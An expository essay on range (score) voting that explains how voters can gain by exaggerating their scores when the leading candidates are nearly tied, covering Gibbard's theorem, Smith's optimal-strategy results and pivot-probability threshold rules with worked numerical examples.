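# Strategic exaggeration in range voting when the leading candidates are nearly tied

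## How range voting works and what counts as an honest score

Range voting is a method for electing a single winner. Each voter gives every candidate a number on a fixed scale, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Some authors call it score voting, evaluative voting or utilitarian voting. Unlike a cross or a ranking, a number can show how strongly a voter feels about a candidate, but nobody can check whether it reflects what the voter actually feels.

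Write sᵢ(c) for the score that voter i gives to candidate c. With n voters, the candidate's total is

S(c) = s₁(c) + s₂(c) + … + sₙ(c),

and c wins if no other candidate has a larger total. Exact ties need a separate rule, such as a coin toss. The end points of the scale are arbitrary: Smith (2000), in *Range voting*, let scores run from −1 to 1, while Macé (2015), in *Voting with Evaluations*, used 0 to 1. Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every score, leaves the order of the totals as it was. Here is a small election on a scale from 0 to 10.

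| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| **Total** | **32** | **34** | **26** |

B wins with 34 points. The margin, which is the difference between the totals of the two leading candidates, is 2. Voters 1, 2 and 3 put A ahead of B by 1, 1 and 2 points, and voters 4 and 5 put B ahead by 3 points each, which gives the same margin, 6 − 4 = 2. Only these differences matter to the contest between A and B, so a voter who gave both candidates a 9 would have the same effect on it as one who gave both a 2. Macé calls this property separability and uses it as the main axiom in deriving additive rules like this one. Three of the five voters prefer A, but they lose because their preference is weak, and supporters of range voting regard that as a merit.

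Approval voting is range voting with only two scores, 0 and 1. Voters approve of as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. On a larger scale, an approval ballot corresponds to an extreme ballot, which gives every candidate either the top or the bottom score. Plurality voting also uses only 0 and 1, but each voter may give a 1 to only one candidate. In *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*, Hillinger (2005) argues for lifting that restriction. He holds that the freedom to give any candidate any score on the scale needs no further justification, and he found no argument in the literature for taking it away.

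When only two scores are available, each voter has to choose a threshold for approval, and that choice can decide the result. If the five voters above approve of every candidate they scored 6 or higher, B beats A by five approvals to four. If they approve only of candidates they scored 7 or higher, A beats B by three to two. The preprint *Utilitarian Approval Voting* (2026) also treats approvals as ratings above a threshold, and proposes a mechanism for setting the threshold so that voters don't have to choose it.

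The idea of scoring candidates is older than the name "range voting". The Republic of Venice chose its doges by an elaborate mixture of votes and lotteries from 1268 to 1789, and Hillinger recounts that some elections there gave each elector three kinds of ball, for favour, opposition and doubt. Albert Heckscher proposed scores between −1 and +1 in an 1892 dissertation. Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn introduced approval voting to the academic literature in 1978, and Smith put forward the version with many possible scores as range voting in 2000. Among its few political users, the Green Party of Utah has elected officers on a scale from 0 to 9.

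### The case for scores

A ranking treats voter 1's preference for A over B and voter 4's preference for B over A as equal and opposite, but in their scores one preference is three times as strong as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes how, when there are only two options, ignoring such differences can let a majority that weakly supports a proposal impose it on a sizable minority that strongly opposes it. Raising the quota for passing a proposal protects the minority, but it also lets a small group block anything. Letting voters express how strongly they feel looks like a better remedy.

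Economists express intensity with utility, a number for how good a voter finds a candidate's victory. Differences between one voter's utilities can be compared, so if B's utility lies halfway between A's and C's, moving from C to B improves the outcome as much for that voter as moving from B to A. Smith defines the best outcome for society as the one with the largest sum of utilities over all voters. If all voters gave their utilities as scores, in units that mean the same for everybody, the candidate with the highest total score would also have the highest total utility, and would therefore be the best outcome by Smith's definition.

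Hillinger offers a second argument for range voting that doesn't require anyone to be a utilitarian. Delegates to a constitutional convention are choosing a voting rule, and each cares only about how he or she will fare under it. A delegate who thinks that any of the N ballots in a future election is equally likely to reflect his or her own preferences will expect a utility of S(c)/N if candidate c wins. Range voting picks the candidate for whom this is largest, so every delegate should vote for range voting. The argument is neat, but it assumes that delegates know nothing about the future. A delegate who already expects to belong to a majority with weak preferences has an obvious reason to prefer majority rule.

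Both arguments work only if the scores are honest and comparable. Smith pointed out that, with no limits on the scores, a single dishonest voter could claim an enormous utility for some candidate and decide the election alone. A fixed scale prevents this by limiting the effect of any one ballot. Pivato (2014), in *Formal utilitarianism and range voting*, made this protection, an absence of "minority overrides", one of the axioms that distinguish range voting from unrestricted summing of values. But the scale also limits what honest voters can express. Someone for whom the election is a matter of life and death can score two candidates at most 10 points apart, and so can someone who is mildly curious about the result. So even if every voter is honest, range voting is certain to find the highest total utility only if everyone's utilities fit on the scale.

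### Why utilities do not come with a scale

Comparability is the harder problem, and it begins with how to measure utility. The standard method uses lotteries. Voter 3, for example, likes A best and C least, so we ask what chance of A, with C as the alternative, would be exactly as good to this voter as having B for certain. If the answer is 60 percent, B's utility is 60 percent of the way from C's to A's. The scores in the table, 8 for A, 6 for B and 3 for C, fit this answer, but so do 10, 6 and 0, or 1,000, 600 and 0. All three sets describe the same preferences over every lottery, so no choice the voter makes could distinguish them.

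If u is a correct utility function for a voter, so is a + b·u for any number a and any positive number b. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, the zero and the size of a unit are conventions, while the ratios between differences are real. The choice of scale doesn't affect one person's decisions, but it matters when adding up several people's utilities, because doubling b for one voter doubles that voter's weight in the sum.

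The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". His 1951 theorem showed that no rule based only on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Amartya Sen later added utilities to Arrow's framework and found that the impossibility remains unless the strength of different people's preferences can also be compared, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains. Sen thought such comparisons legitimate, and sometimes necessary, for a planner judging which social state is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that Arrow's restriction to rankings may be easier to justify for a voting method than for a planner's evaluation.

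Hillinger replies that comparisons are unavoidable, since any decision short of unanimity has losers, and whoever makes it judges, at least implicitly, that the gains outweigh the losses. He adds that a common voting scale makes different voters' gains and losses commensurable. That is true of the scores, since the counting rules give a 7 the same weight whoever casts it, but we can't tell from the ballots whether a 7 represents the same amount of good in two voters' lives.

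### Two ways to fit utilities to the ballot

A voter who wants to score honestly therefore still has something to decide. The honest score has the form

sᵢ(c) = aᵢ + bᵢ·uᵢ(c), with bᵢ greater than zero,

and honesty alone does not fix aᵢ and bᵢ. Two conventions are in use.

Under the first reading, the numbers have fixed meanings: 0 might stand for terrible, 5 for neither good nor bad, and 10 for excellent. Voters grade each candidate against these meanings, regardless of who else is running, and many will give no candidate the highest or lowest score. Hillinger favours this reading and notes that such scales are common. American surveys ask people to rate politicians on a "temperature" scale from 0 to 100, a German survey uses −5 to +5, and schools and customer surveys work the same way. But voters may not share the same meanings. Morreau, in *Grading in Groups* (2016), remarks that the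 interpretation of a grade varies somewhat between people and cases, and counts this as part of what makes grades useful, though it is less useful in an election. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when people's thresholds for awarding grades may differ very widely, a set of grades holds no more information than the rankings behind it, and a close relative of Arrow's impossibility theorem applies.

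The second convention does without shared meanings. Each voter stretches his or her utilities so that the favourite gets the top score, the least liked candidate gets the bottom score, and everyone else falls in between in proportion:

sᵢ(c) = 10 × (uᵢ(c) − lowest uᵢ) / (highest uᵢ − lowest uᵢ).

Smith calls this "scaled utility voting". Macé gives the same formula for relative utilitarianism, a counting rule that does the stretching after the votes are in. The formula treats the distance from best to worst candidate as equally important for every voter. This is itself a comparison between voters, so the formula is not a neutral way around the problem of comparison, though it can look like one.

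If the five voters of the first table had been grading against fixed meanings and now stretch the same utilities, their ballots become these.

| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| **Total** | **34** | **32** | **10** |

A now wins by the same margin that B had before. Stretching the scores has changed how much the voters weigh against one another, although no voter's opinions have changed and each voter's gaps keep their proportions. Voters 1 and 2 had used only 2 points of the scale, so stretching multiplies their gaps by five. The other three had used 5 points, so their gaps only double.

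The right winner depends on why voters 1 and 2 bunched their scores. If they see little difference among the three candidates, B's victory gives the highest total utility, and stretching prevents it by inflating a faint preference. If they care as much as the others but score cautiously, stretching corrects a distortion and A should win. Voters submit identical ballots in both cases. The choice of convention stops mattering only when all voters have the same difference in utility between their best and worst candidates, because stretching then multiplies everyone's gaps by the same factor. Smith's guarantee that honest stretched ballots elect the best candidate for society assumes that this difference is the same for all voters.

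Stretching also makes a score depend on who else is standing, and Arrow used that as an argument against adding utilities. In his example, converted here to a scale from 0 to 10, two voters give x 10, y 9 and z 0, and a third gives y 10, x 5 and z 0. Candidate y wins by 28 to 25. Everyone ranks z last, so z's withdrawal ought to change nothing. But if the voters then stretch their scores over the remaining two, x gets 10 from each of the first two voters, y gets 10 from the third, and x wins by 20 to 10. Hillinger answers that voters who grade against fixed meanings would leave their scores alone, and y would still win. He is right about such voters, but the rule does not control how people vote, and elsewhere in the same paper he concedes that voters in a two-way contest have a strong incentive to use the entire scale.

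### Is stretching already strategic?

If scores have fixed meanings, stretching them to fill the scale is dishonest. A voter who thinks A deserves a 7 and writes 10 has reported something false and gained influence by it. Macé leans toward this view. He writes that rescaling is legitimate for utilities that have no common scale, but not necessarily appropriate for scores that voters give on a common one. With only two candidates, the suspicion of dishonesty is hard to dismiss, because the stretched ballot gives one candidate 10 and the other 0, just as a purely calculating voter would.

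On the other hand, utilities have no natural scale, so stretching them to fill the range doesn't misrepresent them. The voter keeps the order of the candidates and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The ballot depends only on the voter's utilities for the candidates, not on the polls, so it is the same whether the race is close or hopeless. Smith therefore classes scaled utility voting as honest but irrational, meaning that a voter who knew the polls could usually do better. This seems the more useful place to draw the line between honesty and strategy, because a strategic vote responds to how other people are likely to vote.

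A ballot is sincere if its scores are proportional to the voter's utilities after these are fitted to the scale by either convention. A voter exaggerates by widening the score difference between two candidates beyond the sincere one. The convention must be chosen first, because the same 10 for A can be sincere under one and exaggerated under the other. A voter manipulates by casting an insincere ballot to get a better result, and a rule is manipulable if some voter, in some situation, gains by doing so.

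Whether exaggerating can change the winner depends on the margin. A near tie is a margin small enough for the voter or group in question to overturn, so the same margin can be a near tie for one voter but not for another. In the first table, B leads A by 2 points, and voter 1, who prefers A, has put only 1 point between them on a scale that allows 10. Using the other 9 points would be more than enough to elect A. Stretching leaves less room to exaggerate but does not eliminate it. In the second table, A leads B by 2 points, and voter 4, who prefers B, has put 6 points between them and could add 4 more.

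## How a near tie rewards exaggeration

How large a lead exaggeration can overturn is easier to calculate if we assume that everyone knows how everyone else has voted. Endriss (2017), in the lecture slides *Strategic Manipulation*, calls this assumption fairly realistic for a small committee, such as a university department deciding whom to hire. In a large election, polls may be accurate enough for groups of voters to act on, though not for individuals.

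On a scale from 0 to M, let candidate A lead candidate B by D points when all ballots are sincere. Voter i prefers B and has put a gap of gᵢ = sᵢ(B) − sᵢ(A) points between them. The widest possible gap is M, which the voter reaches by scoring B at M and A at 0. This adds M − gᵢ points to B's side of the contest. If a group of such voters does it and nobody else changes anything, B overtakes A when

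the sum of (M − gᵢ) over the group is greater than D.

For example, in an election scored from 0 to 10, A has 612 points and B has 608, including one voter's scores of 6 for A and 8 for B. That voter favors B by 2 points out of a possible 10, so exaggerating could shift the margin by another 8, more than A's lead of 4. Changing the 8 to a 10 and the 6 to a 0 raises B to 610 and lowers A to 606, so B wins. Lowering A's score would have been enough, but raising only B's would have left A ahead.

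Suppose A leads by 400 points in a larger electorate. Each voter with the same scores can still reduce that lead by 8 points by exaggerating, so 50 of them can produce a tie and 51 can elect B. A lead of 400 is therefore a near tie for a campaign that can persuade 51 such voters to exaggerate. One voter acting alone cannot overturn a lead of 10 or more.

Exaggerating can also elect a third candidate. This can't happen if B started in second place and the group changes only its scores for A and B, because B's total can't fall and no other candidate's total rises. But suppose B started third, with totals of 612 for A, 611 for C and 608 for B. After the same voter exaggerates, B has 610, A has 606, and C wins with 611. If the voter had given C at least 2 points, withdrawing them as well would still elect B. A voter who had already scored C at 0 has no points to withdraw, and the winner changes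 from their second choice to their last.

### Who has room to exaggerate

The smaller a voter's sincere gap, the more exaggeration adds to it. On a scale from 0 to 10, the figures are these.

| Sincere gap | Points added | Effect on the contest multiplied by | Voters needed to overturn a lead of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 45 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 51 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 81 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.25 | 201 |
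| 10 | 0 | 1 | no number is enough |

A voter whose sincere scores for A and B differ by 1 can, by exaggerating, have as much effect as ten sincere voters with the same opinion. A voter who already scores B at 10 and A at 0 can't increase their effect. Exaggeration therefore removes the extra weight that range voting gives to strong preferences.

If scores have fixed meanings, the voters with the most room to exaggerate have the least at stake. A voter who scores the two leading candidates 1 point apart hardly cares which of them wins and may not bother to exaggerate. Exaggeration is more tempting for voters who have set their scores relative to a third candidate they detest. A voter who scores B at 10, A at 9 and C at 0 could widen the gap between A and B by 9 points. The choice between A and B may matter a great deal to this voter, even if it matters much less than defeating C.

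*Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (Darlington, 2018) simulates an election to find how few voters need to exaggerate to change the winner. Its 999 voters are normally distributed along a line, with candidate A at the centre and B about a quarter of a standard deviation to the right. Each voter rates a candidate at 10 minus the distance between them, so 551 voters prefer A and 448 prefer B. Darlington then made B's supporters exaggerate one at a time, starting from the far right. Each gave B the highest rating found on any sincere ballot and A the lowest. B won after nine voters, fewer than 1 percent of the total, had exaggerated. Any nine of B's 448 supporters could have changed the result, as could some groups of eight.

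These numbers follow from the condition above. The sincere ratings run from about 6.65 to 10, so the scale is about 3.35 wide. The candidates are so close together that no voter's ratings of them differ by more than 0.257, and A's lead totals only about 26 points over all 999 ballots. By exaggerating, a voter on the far right can shift the margin by about 3.1 points, so nine such voters can overcome A's lead. Voters about midway between the candidates rate them almost equally and can shift the margin by almost the full 3.35, so eight of them are enough.

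Darlington calls this tipping a landslide. A has a landslide lead in the number of voters who prefer each candidate, but range voting goes by scores, and A's average lead per ballot is less than 1 percent of the width of the scale. A candidate can have a comfortable majority and still be nearly tied in the totals. This is most likely when the front-runners (the two candidates expected to have the highest totals) are so alike that most voters score them almost the same.

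### Two candidates: easy to play, hard to believe

With only two candidates, a voter can choose the best ballot without knowing how anyone else votes. Let d be B's lead over A on the other ballots, negative if B is behind, and let x be the voter's score for B minus their score for A, which can range from −M to M. B wins if d + x is greater than zero. Increasing x can turn a defeat for B into a victory but never the reverse. For a voter who prefers B, the extreme ballot x = M is therefore dominant, meaning it is at least as good as any other ballot, whatever the other voters do.

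This holds at any margin. If B is 300 points behind, the extra points don't change the result, but the voter loses nothing by giving them. Darlington observes that every exaggerated ballot helps the favoured candidate, except for the rare voter whose sincere scores already reach both ends of the scale.

In range voting between two candidates, a voter's best strategy is simply to give the preferred candidate the highest score and the other the lowest. This is untruthful if scores have fixed meanings, but not if voters stretch their utilities to fill the scale. Either way, vote counters learn which candidate the voter prefers but not how strongly.

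Another of Darlington's examples, on a scale from 0 to 100, is an extreme case. Ninety-eight voters rate A one point above B, and one voter rates A at 0 and B at 100, so B wins by 2 points. B wins however slightly the lone voter really prefers B. If that voter's sincere ratings put B ahead by g points, A would have led by 98 − g, and exaggerating shifts the margin toward B by 100 − g, which is always 2 more. Supporters of range voting can defend the result if the real gap is 100, but if it is 1, one person has overruled 98 others whose preferences were just as strong.

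Darlington also argues that any rule for two candidates other than majority rule must invite exaggeration, because it counts some of a candidate's supporters for more than others, and voters who notice will give whatever answer counts most. The argument works for rules that treat all voters alike and both candidates alike, but not for every rule. If B needs two thirds of the votes to win, for example, all of B's supporters still count equally and nobody has a reason to lie.

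The same conflict arises beyond two-candidate elections. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, study collective decisions in which nobody can pay anyone else. They call a rule efficient if no other rule would raise some people's expected utility without lowering anyone else's, with expected utility calculated before people know their own preferences. Efficient rules pick the outcome with the highest weighted sum of utilities, so they work like range voting, except that some people's scores may count for more than others'. Kikuchi and Koriyama identify the incentive to exaggerate as the obstacle to honest reporting under such rules.

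### Three candidates: no ballot is always best

With a third candidate, a voter no longer has a dominant ballot. Suppose the voter likes A best, B second and C least, and the scale again runs from 0 to 10. Here are two possible sets of totals from the other voters.

| Close contest | A | B | C | What the voter's ballot must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 600 | 605 | 500 | put A more than 5 points above B |
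| B and C | 500 | 600 | 605 | put B more than 5 points above C |

When A and B are close, the voter can elect A by scoring A at 10 and B at 4 or less. This may mean shading B, which is giving B less than the sincere score to help a rival. When B and C are close, A can't win, and the voter can elect B by giving B at least 6 and C nothing. No ballot achieves both results, because B's score would have to be both 4 or less and 6 or more. The best score for B, the middle candidate, depends on which two candidates are close, and the voter can't work that out from his or her own opinions.

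A voter may need to know how others will vote without needing to lie. *Fully sincere voting* (Wolitzky, 2009) shows this with an example from approval voting, where our voter would be choosing between approving A alone and approving both A and B. If everyone else is voting for B, approving A alone is arguably the honest way to express a preference for A. If everyone else is voting for C, approving both A and B is the honest way to express a preference for either of them over C. The best ballot depends on how others vote, but it is honest in both cases. In a two-candidate election with fixed meanings, the best ballot is always the same and nearly always dishonest. Wolitzky concludes that requiring a dominant ballot may be too strict if the aim is only to avoid rewarding dishonesty. That aim requires the best ballot to be honest in every situation, but not to be the same ballot each time.

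### Gibbard's theorem

No cleverer way of counting scores would bring the dominant ballot back. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved this not just for voting but for any procedure in which people's actions determine an outcome without the help of chance. He called such a procedure a game form. It consists of a set of possible outcomes, a set of actions for each participant, and a function g that assigns one outcome to every combination of actions:

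g(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) = x.

In range voting, each action sᵢ is a completed ballot and the outcome x is the winner. Gibbard calls a game form straightforward if every participant has a dominant action, whatever their preferences among the outcomes. A dictator is a participant who can bring about any possible outcome, whatever the others do. Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator.

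Range voting with three or more candidates can elect any of them, and with at least three voters nobody can force a result alone. It therefore can't be straightforward. (For the theorem to apply exactly, a fixed order of candidates has to settle ties instead of a coin toss.)

The lecture slides *Allan Gibbard* (Vlek, 2009) outline the proof. Suppose a game form g is straightforward, and choose a dominant action for each participant under each possible ranking of the outcomes. Combining these choices with g produces a rule that picks a winner from the participants' rankings, and nobody can gain under it by reporting a false ranking. Gibbard uses this rule to construct a collective ranking, placing x above y if x wins when all participants move x and y to the top of their rankings while keeping their own order between the two. The collective ranking satisfies all the conditions in Arrow's theorem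 except the ban on dictators, so it must have a dictator, who is also a dictator in the original game form.

The proof can use rankings even though the ballots may contain scores, because a dominant action is one that does at least as well as any other against every possible set of other ballots. Once the other ballots are fixed, each action leads to a definite winner, and a voter comparing two winners needs to know only which is better, not by how much.

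Under the more familiar Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any rule that uses ranked ballots and has at least three possible winners is either dictatorial or manipulable. Each voter's only honest ballot under such a rule is the true ranking, so it is clear what counts as manipulation. Endriss (2007), in *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots*, points out that approval voting does not fit this assumption. A voter who prefers A to B and B to C can approve A alone or both A and B, and neither ballot misrepresents that order. Range voting has the same difficulty, because a voter's honest scores depend on how he or she fits utilities to the scale. Gibbard's more general theorem avoids the problem because, as Vlek notes, a game form does not specify which action is honest.

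With three or more candidates, range voting is manipulable under any convention for turning utilities into sincere ballots, whether voters grade against fixed meanings or stretch their utilities to fill the scale. If no voter could ever gain by departing from the convention, the sincere ballot would always be dominant, and Gibbard's theorem rules that out. The choice between these two conventions affects whether range voting is manipulable only when there are two candidates.

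The theorem establishes that some voter, with some preferences, has no ballot that is best in every situation. It does not measure how often this causes trouble, which depends partly on how often near ties occur, or how much the manipulator gains and other people lose. In Vlek's words, manipulability means "it's not guaranteed that they can't", and ignorance, integrity or stupidity may well stop people who could. Vlek adds the philosopher Robert Simon's comment that this ignorance and stupidity are "just the ordinary conditions of human existence". The theorem also applies to plurality voting and every sensible ranking rule with three or more candidates, so by itself it is no reason to prefer them to range voting.

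Strategic voting does not always require a misordered ballot, which scores a less liked candidate above a more liked one. The voter who preferred A to B to C needed a different score for B in each situation, but never one above A's or below C's.

### The best ballot for a voter who knows the totals

Smith (2005) showed in *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems* that a fully informed voter always has a best ballot that uses only the top and bottom scores and never scores a worse candidate above a better one. The voter finds the best candidate the ballot could elect, gives the top score to that candidate and everyone better, and gives the bottom score to everyone else.

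Suppose the voter would sincerely score A, B, C and D as 10, 7, 4 and 0, respectively.

| | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other voters' totals | 590 | 606 | 612 | 609 | |
| With the sincere ballot (10, 7, 4, 0) | 600 | 613 | 616 | 609 | C |
| With Smith's ballot (10, 10, 0, 0) | 600 | 616 | 612 | 609 | B |

A can't score more than 600 points, so B is the best candidate who can win. The sincere ballot fails to elect B because it gives 4 points to C, B's closest rival.

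The undated web page *Examples in which best Range Voting strategy is "dishonest" approval-style*, also by Smith, gives a short proof, spelled out here. Suppose a ballot elects X, the best electable candidate. Changing it into Smith's ballot can't reduce X's total or increase the total of anyone the voter likes less, so X still beats those candidates. The change may help candidates the voter likes better than X, but none of them can overtake X, because X is the best candidate the voter can elect, so X wins.

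Smith's result is that the voter loses nothing by choosing a ballot that is extreme and in order, but other ballots may do equally well. In the example, scores of 10, 9, 1 and 0 also elect B, by 615 to C's 613. A ballot that gives 10 to B and 0 to everyone else also elects B, although it puts A and B in the wrong order.

Giving the favourite the top score is safe even for a voter who knows nothing about the totals, because raising the favourite's score can't cause anyone else to win. Voting for the favourite isn't always safe under plurality voting, where the voter in the example would have to abandon A to help B.

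Smith's argument assumes that every set of totals produces a single winner. Endriss (2012), in *Sincerity and manipulation under approval voting*, asked what happens when several candidates tie for the lead. In his example there are four candidates, again called A, B, C and D from our voter's favourite to the least liked. The other voters have given them 9, 10, 9 and 10 approvals respectively. Approving A and B elects B, and approving A alone leaves A, B and D tied. Approving A and C, which is a misordered ballot because it passes over B, produces a four-way tie.

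If a fair draw settles ties, a voter who maximises expected utility will never like the four-way tie best. But suppose a chairperson chooses among the tied candidates, and the voter thinks the chairperson is equally likely to prefer A or to rank C first and D second. If the voter's utilities for A, B, C and D are 10, 5, 4 and 0, the four-way tie gives an even chance of A or C, for an expected utility of 7. The three-way tie gives an even chance of A or D, for an expected utility of 5, the same as B's outright victory, so the misordered ballot is the best one.

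Endriss proves that cases like this cannot occur if the voter's attitude to ties meets a few modest conditions. One is that removing a candidate whom the voter likes less than the tie itself should not make the tie less attractive. The voter facing the chairperson violates this condition, because C is worth 4 and the four-way tie is worth 7, yet removing C lowers the tie's value to 5.

Exact ties are rare in a large electorate, and knowing the totals is the harder requirement to meet. A voter who has only a poll can't be sure which candidate is the best one their ballot could elect, so they have to weigh each possible tie by its pivot probability. This is the chance, per point of difference between the scores a ballot gives two candidates, that the ballot decides the election between them.

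## Choosing scores when the result is uncertain

A voter who has only a poll to go on can think of the election as a set of possible two-way races and ask what a ballot is worth in each of them. Suppose the ballot gives candidates i and j the scores b(i) and b(j), and the voter's utilities for them are u(i) and u(j). Let p(i,j) be the pivot probability for this pair. If i has the higher score, the ballot changes the winner from j to i with probability [b(i) − b(j)] · p(i,j). The change is worth u(i) − u(j) to the voter, which is negative if the voter likes i less. Adding up all the pairs gives the expected gain from casting the ballot instead of abstaining:

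expected gain = the sum over all pairs of [b(i) − b(j)] · p(i,j) · [u(i) − u(j)].

*A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993) bases its account of strategic voting on this formula. *Preference Intensity Representation* (Núñez and Laslier, 2014) uses it to examine whether a finer scale is useful to strategic voters.

The formula assumes that a ballot's chance of deciding a race is proportional to the score difference. This is nearly exact in a large election because, before the count, a lead of 3 points is about as likely as a lead of 4. A difference of 10 points can therefore overturn about ten times as many equally likely leads as a difference of 1. The formula also ignores near ties among three or more candidates because they are much rarer than near ties between two. Finally, it holds the pivot probabilities fixed while the voter compares ballots, which is reasonable in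 a large electorate because one ballot can't noticeably change which races are likely to be close. In a committee of five, a single score of 10 might make B a contender, and the conclusions below can fail.

### Why the best score is at one end of the scale

Each term of the formula splits into a part that depends on b(i) and a part that depends on b(j):

[b(i) − b(j)] · p(i,j) · [u(i) − u(j)] = b(i) · p(i,j) · [u(i) − u(j)] + b(j) · p(i,j) · [u(j) − u(i)].

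Collecting everything that multiplies the same candidate's score turns the expected gain into the sum of b(i) · w(i) over all candidates, where

w(i) = the sum over all other candidates j of p(i,j) · [u(i) − u(j)].

In *Approval Voting*, Weber calls w(i) the voter's "prospective ranking" of candidate i. Each extra point for i adds w(i) to the expected gain, however many points i already has. The voter should therefore give i the top score if w(i) is positive and no points if it is negative. A middle score is as good only if w(i) is exactly zero. Because range voting lets the voter choose each score separately, some ballot that uses only the top and bottom scores is always among the best.

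Take a voter with utilities of 10, 6 and 0 for A, B and C, and suppose that p(A,B) is 0.6, p(B,C) is 0.3 and p(A,C) is 0.1. These are relative figures: given that some two candidates are nearly tied, there is a 60 percent chance that they are A and B. The true pivot probabilities in a large election are far smaller, but multiplying all of them by the same number doesn't change the sign of any weight. The weight on B is

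w(B) = 0.6 × (6 − 10) + 0.3 × (6 − 0) = −2.4 + 1.8 = −0.6,

so B should get the bottom score. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) trade places, the weight becomes −1.2 + 3.6 = +2.4, and B should get the top score.

| | p(A,B) = 0.6, p(B,C) = 0.3 | p(A,B) = 0.3, p(B,C) = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on A | +3.4 | +2.2 |
| Weight on B | −0.6 | +2.4 |
| Weight on C | −2.8 | −4.6 |
| Expected gain from scores 10, 6, 0 | 30.4 | 36.4 |
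| Expected gain from scores 10, 0, 0 | 34 | 22 |
| Expected gain from scores 10, 10, 0 | 28 | 46 |

The sincere ballot is second best in both columns, and a voter who exaggerates in the wrong direction does worse than a sincere one. But a voter who thinks the two columns are equally likely still gains more on average from the ballot 10, 10, 0 (37) than from the sincere ballot (33.4). Averaging over the voter's uncertainty produces a new set of pivot probabilities, here 0.45 for both races, and the best score for B is again at one end.

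The strength of the voter's preferences affects only whether B gets the lowest or the highest score. With the first set of probabilities, w(B) equals 0.9 · u(B) − 6, which changes sign when B's utility is about 6.67. A voter who values B at 6.6 should therefore give B a 0, and one who values B at 6.7 should give B a 10. A voter who cares ten times as much about the whole election has weights ten times as large, but the same best ballot. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the weights. A strategic voter's best ballot is therefore the same whether scores have fixed meanings or stretch to fill the scale.

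The favorite's weight is never negative and the least liked candidate's is never positive, so in a three-candidate race a strategic voter only has to work out the middle candidate's score. Weber explains that under plurality voting, a strategic voter supports the candidate with the largest weight, who is B in the second column of the table.

Smith (2009), in *Range voting optimal strategy theorem*, treats the choice of scores as a linear programme, a problem in which the quantity to maximise changes in proportion to each variable and the variables have fixed limits. Such a problem always has a best solution at a corner of the permitted region, and the corners here are the extreme ballots. Smith had offered a quicker proof in 2005, which picks the race with the largest product of pivot probability and utility difference and puts its two candidates at opposite ends of the scale. An extreme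 ballot is indeed best, but this method doesn't always find the right one. Suppose a voter has utilities of 10, 9, 5 and 0 for W, X, Y and Z, and the relative pivot probabilities are 0.4 for Y and Z, 0.35 for W and Y, and 0.25 for X and Y. The race between Y and Z has the largest product, so the method would put Y at the top and Z at the bottom. But the voter prefers Y's opponent in the other two races, and together they outweigh the first. The weight on Y is 2 − 1.75 − 1 = −0.75, so Y belongs at the bottom along with Z.

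### Thresholds for voters who know little

A voter who knows nothing about how others will vote has no reason to think one pair of candidates likelier to be nearly tied than another. If every pair has the same pivot probability p and there are m candidates, the weight simplifies to

w(i) = p · m · [u(i) − the average of the voter's utilities].

The voter should give the top score to every candidate who is better than average and the bottom score to the rest. With utilities of 10, 6 and 0, the average is 5.33, so A and B both get a 10. Janson and Smith (2024), in *Better-than-average uniform random variables and Eulerian numbers*, point out that the argument assumes no particular theory of how other people vote, only that the voter's uncertainty is the same for every candidate. Weber's example of such an election is a professional society electing an officer from a committee's list of well-qualified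 nominees, when members have little idea whom their colleagues support.

Janson and Smith also work out how many candidates such a voter would approve. If a voter's utilities for five candidates are independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chances of giving the top score to exactly two or exactly three candidates are each 11 in 24. The chances of giving it to exactly one or exactly four are each 1 in 24.

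Voters in political elections rarely know nothing about the candidates' chances, and the above-average rule can produce the wrong score when one candidate clearly can't win. Suppose a voter has utilities of 10, 6, 5 and 0 for A, B, C and D, and everyone knows that D can't win. Including D lowers the average to 5.25, which puts B above the threshold. The average for the three candidates who have a chance is 7, so B should get the bottom score.

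Smith's 2009 theorem gives a more general threshold. Let P(i) be candidate i's chance of winning, and suppose that the pivot probability for any two candidates is proportional to the product of their chances. Then w(i) is proportional to P(i) · [u(i) − T], where

T = the sum over all candidates of P(j) · u(j).

T is the winner's expected utility to the voter before the count. The voter should give the top score to every candidate whose utility is above T and the bottom score to everyone else. If A, B and C have utilities of 10, 6 and 0 and chances of winning of 50, 30 and 20 percent, T is 6.8 and B gets the bottom score. If A's and C's chances are swapped, T falls to 3.8 and B gets the top score. The above-average rule is the special case in which all candidates have equal chances. Smith credits the theorem to work by Hoffman, Merrill, and Brams and Fishburn in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

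A threshold rule can never produce a misordered ballot, because anyone better than an approved candidate is also above the threshold. Weber shows that this holds under a weaker condition than Smith's. If candidate i is twice as likely as candidate j to be in a close race with one other candidate, for example, the condition requires i to be twice as likely as j to be in a close race with any other candidate. Even this condition can fail when two candidates tend to gain and lose support together.

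### The leader rule

Suppose the polls show that A and B are the front-runners, so that p(A,B) is far larger than any other pivot probability. The weight on A is then close to p(A,B) · [u(A) − u(B)], and the weight on B is close to the negative of that. The voter should give the top score to the front-runner they prefer and the bottom score to the other, even if they would sincerely score the two 10 and 9.

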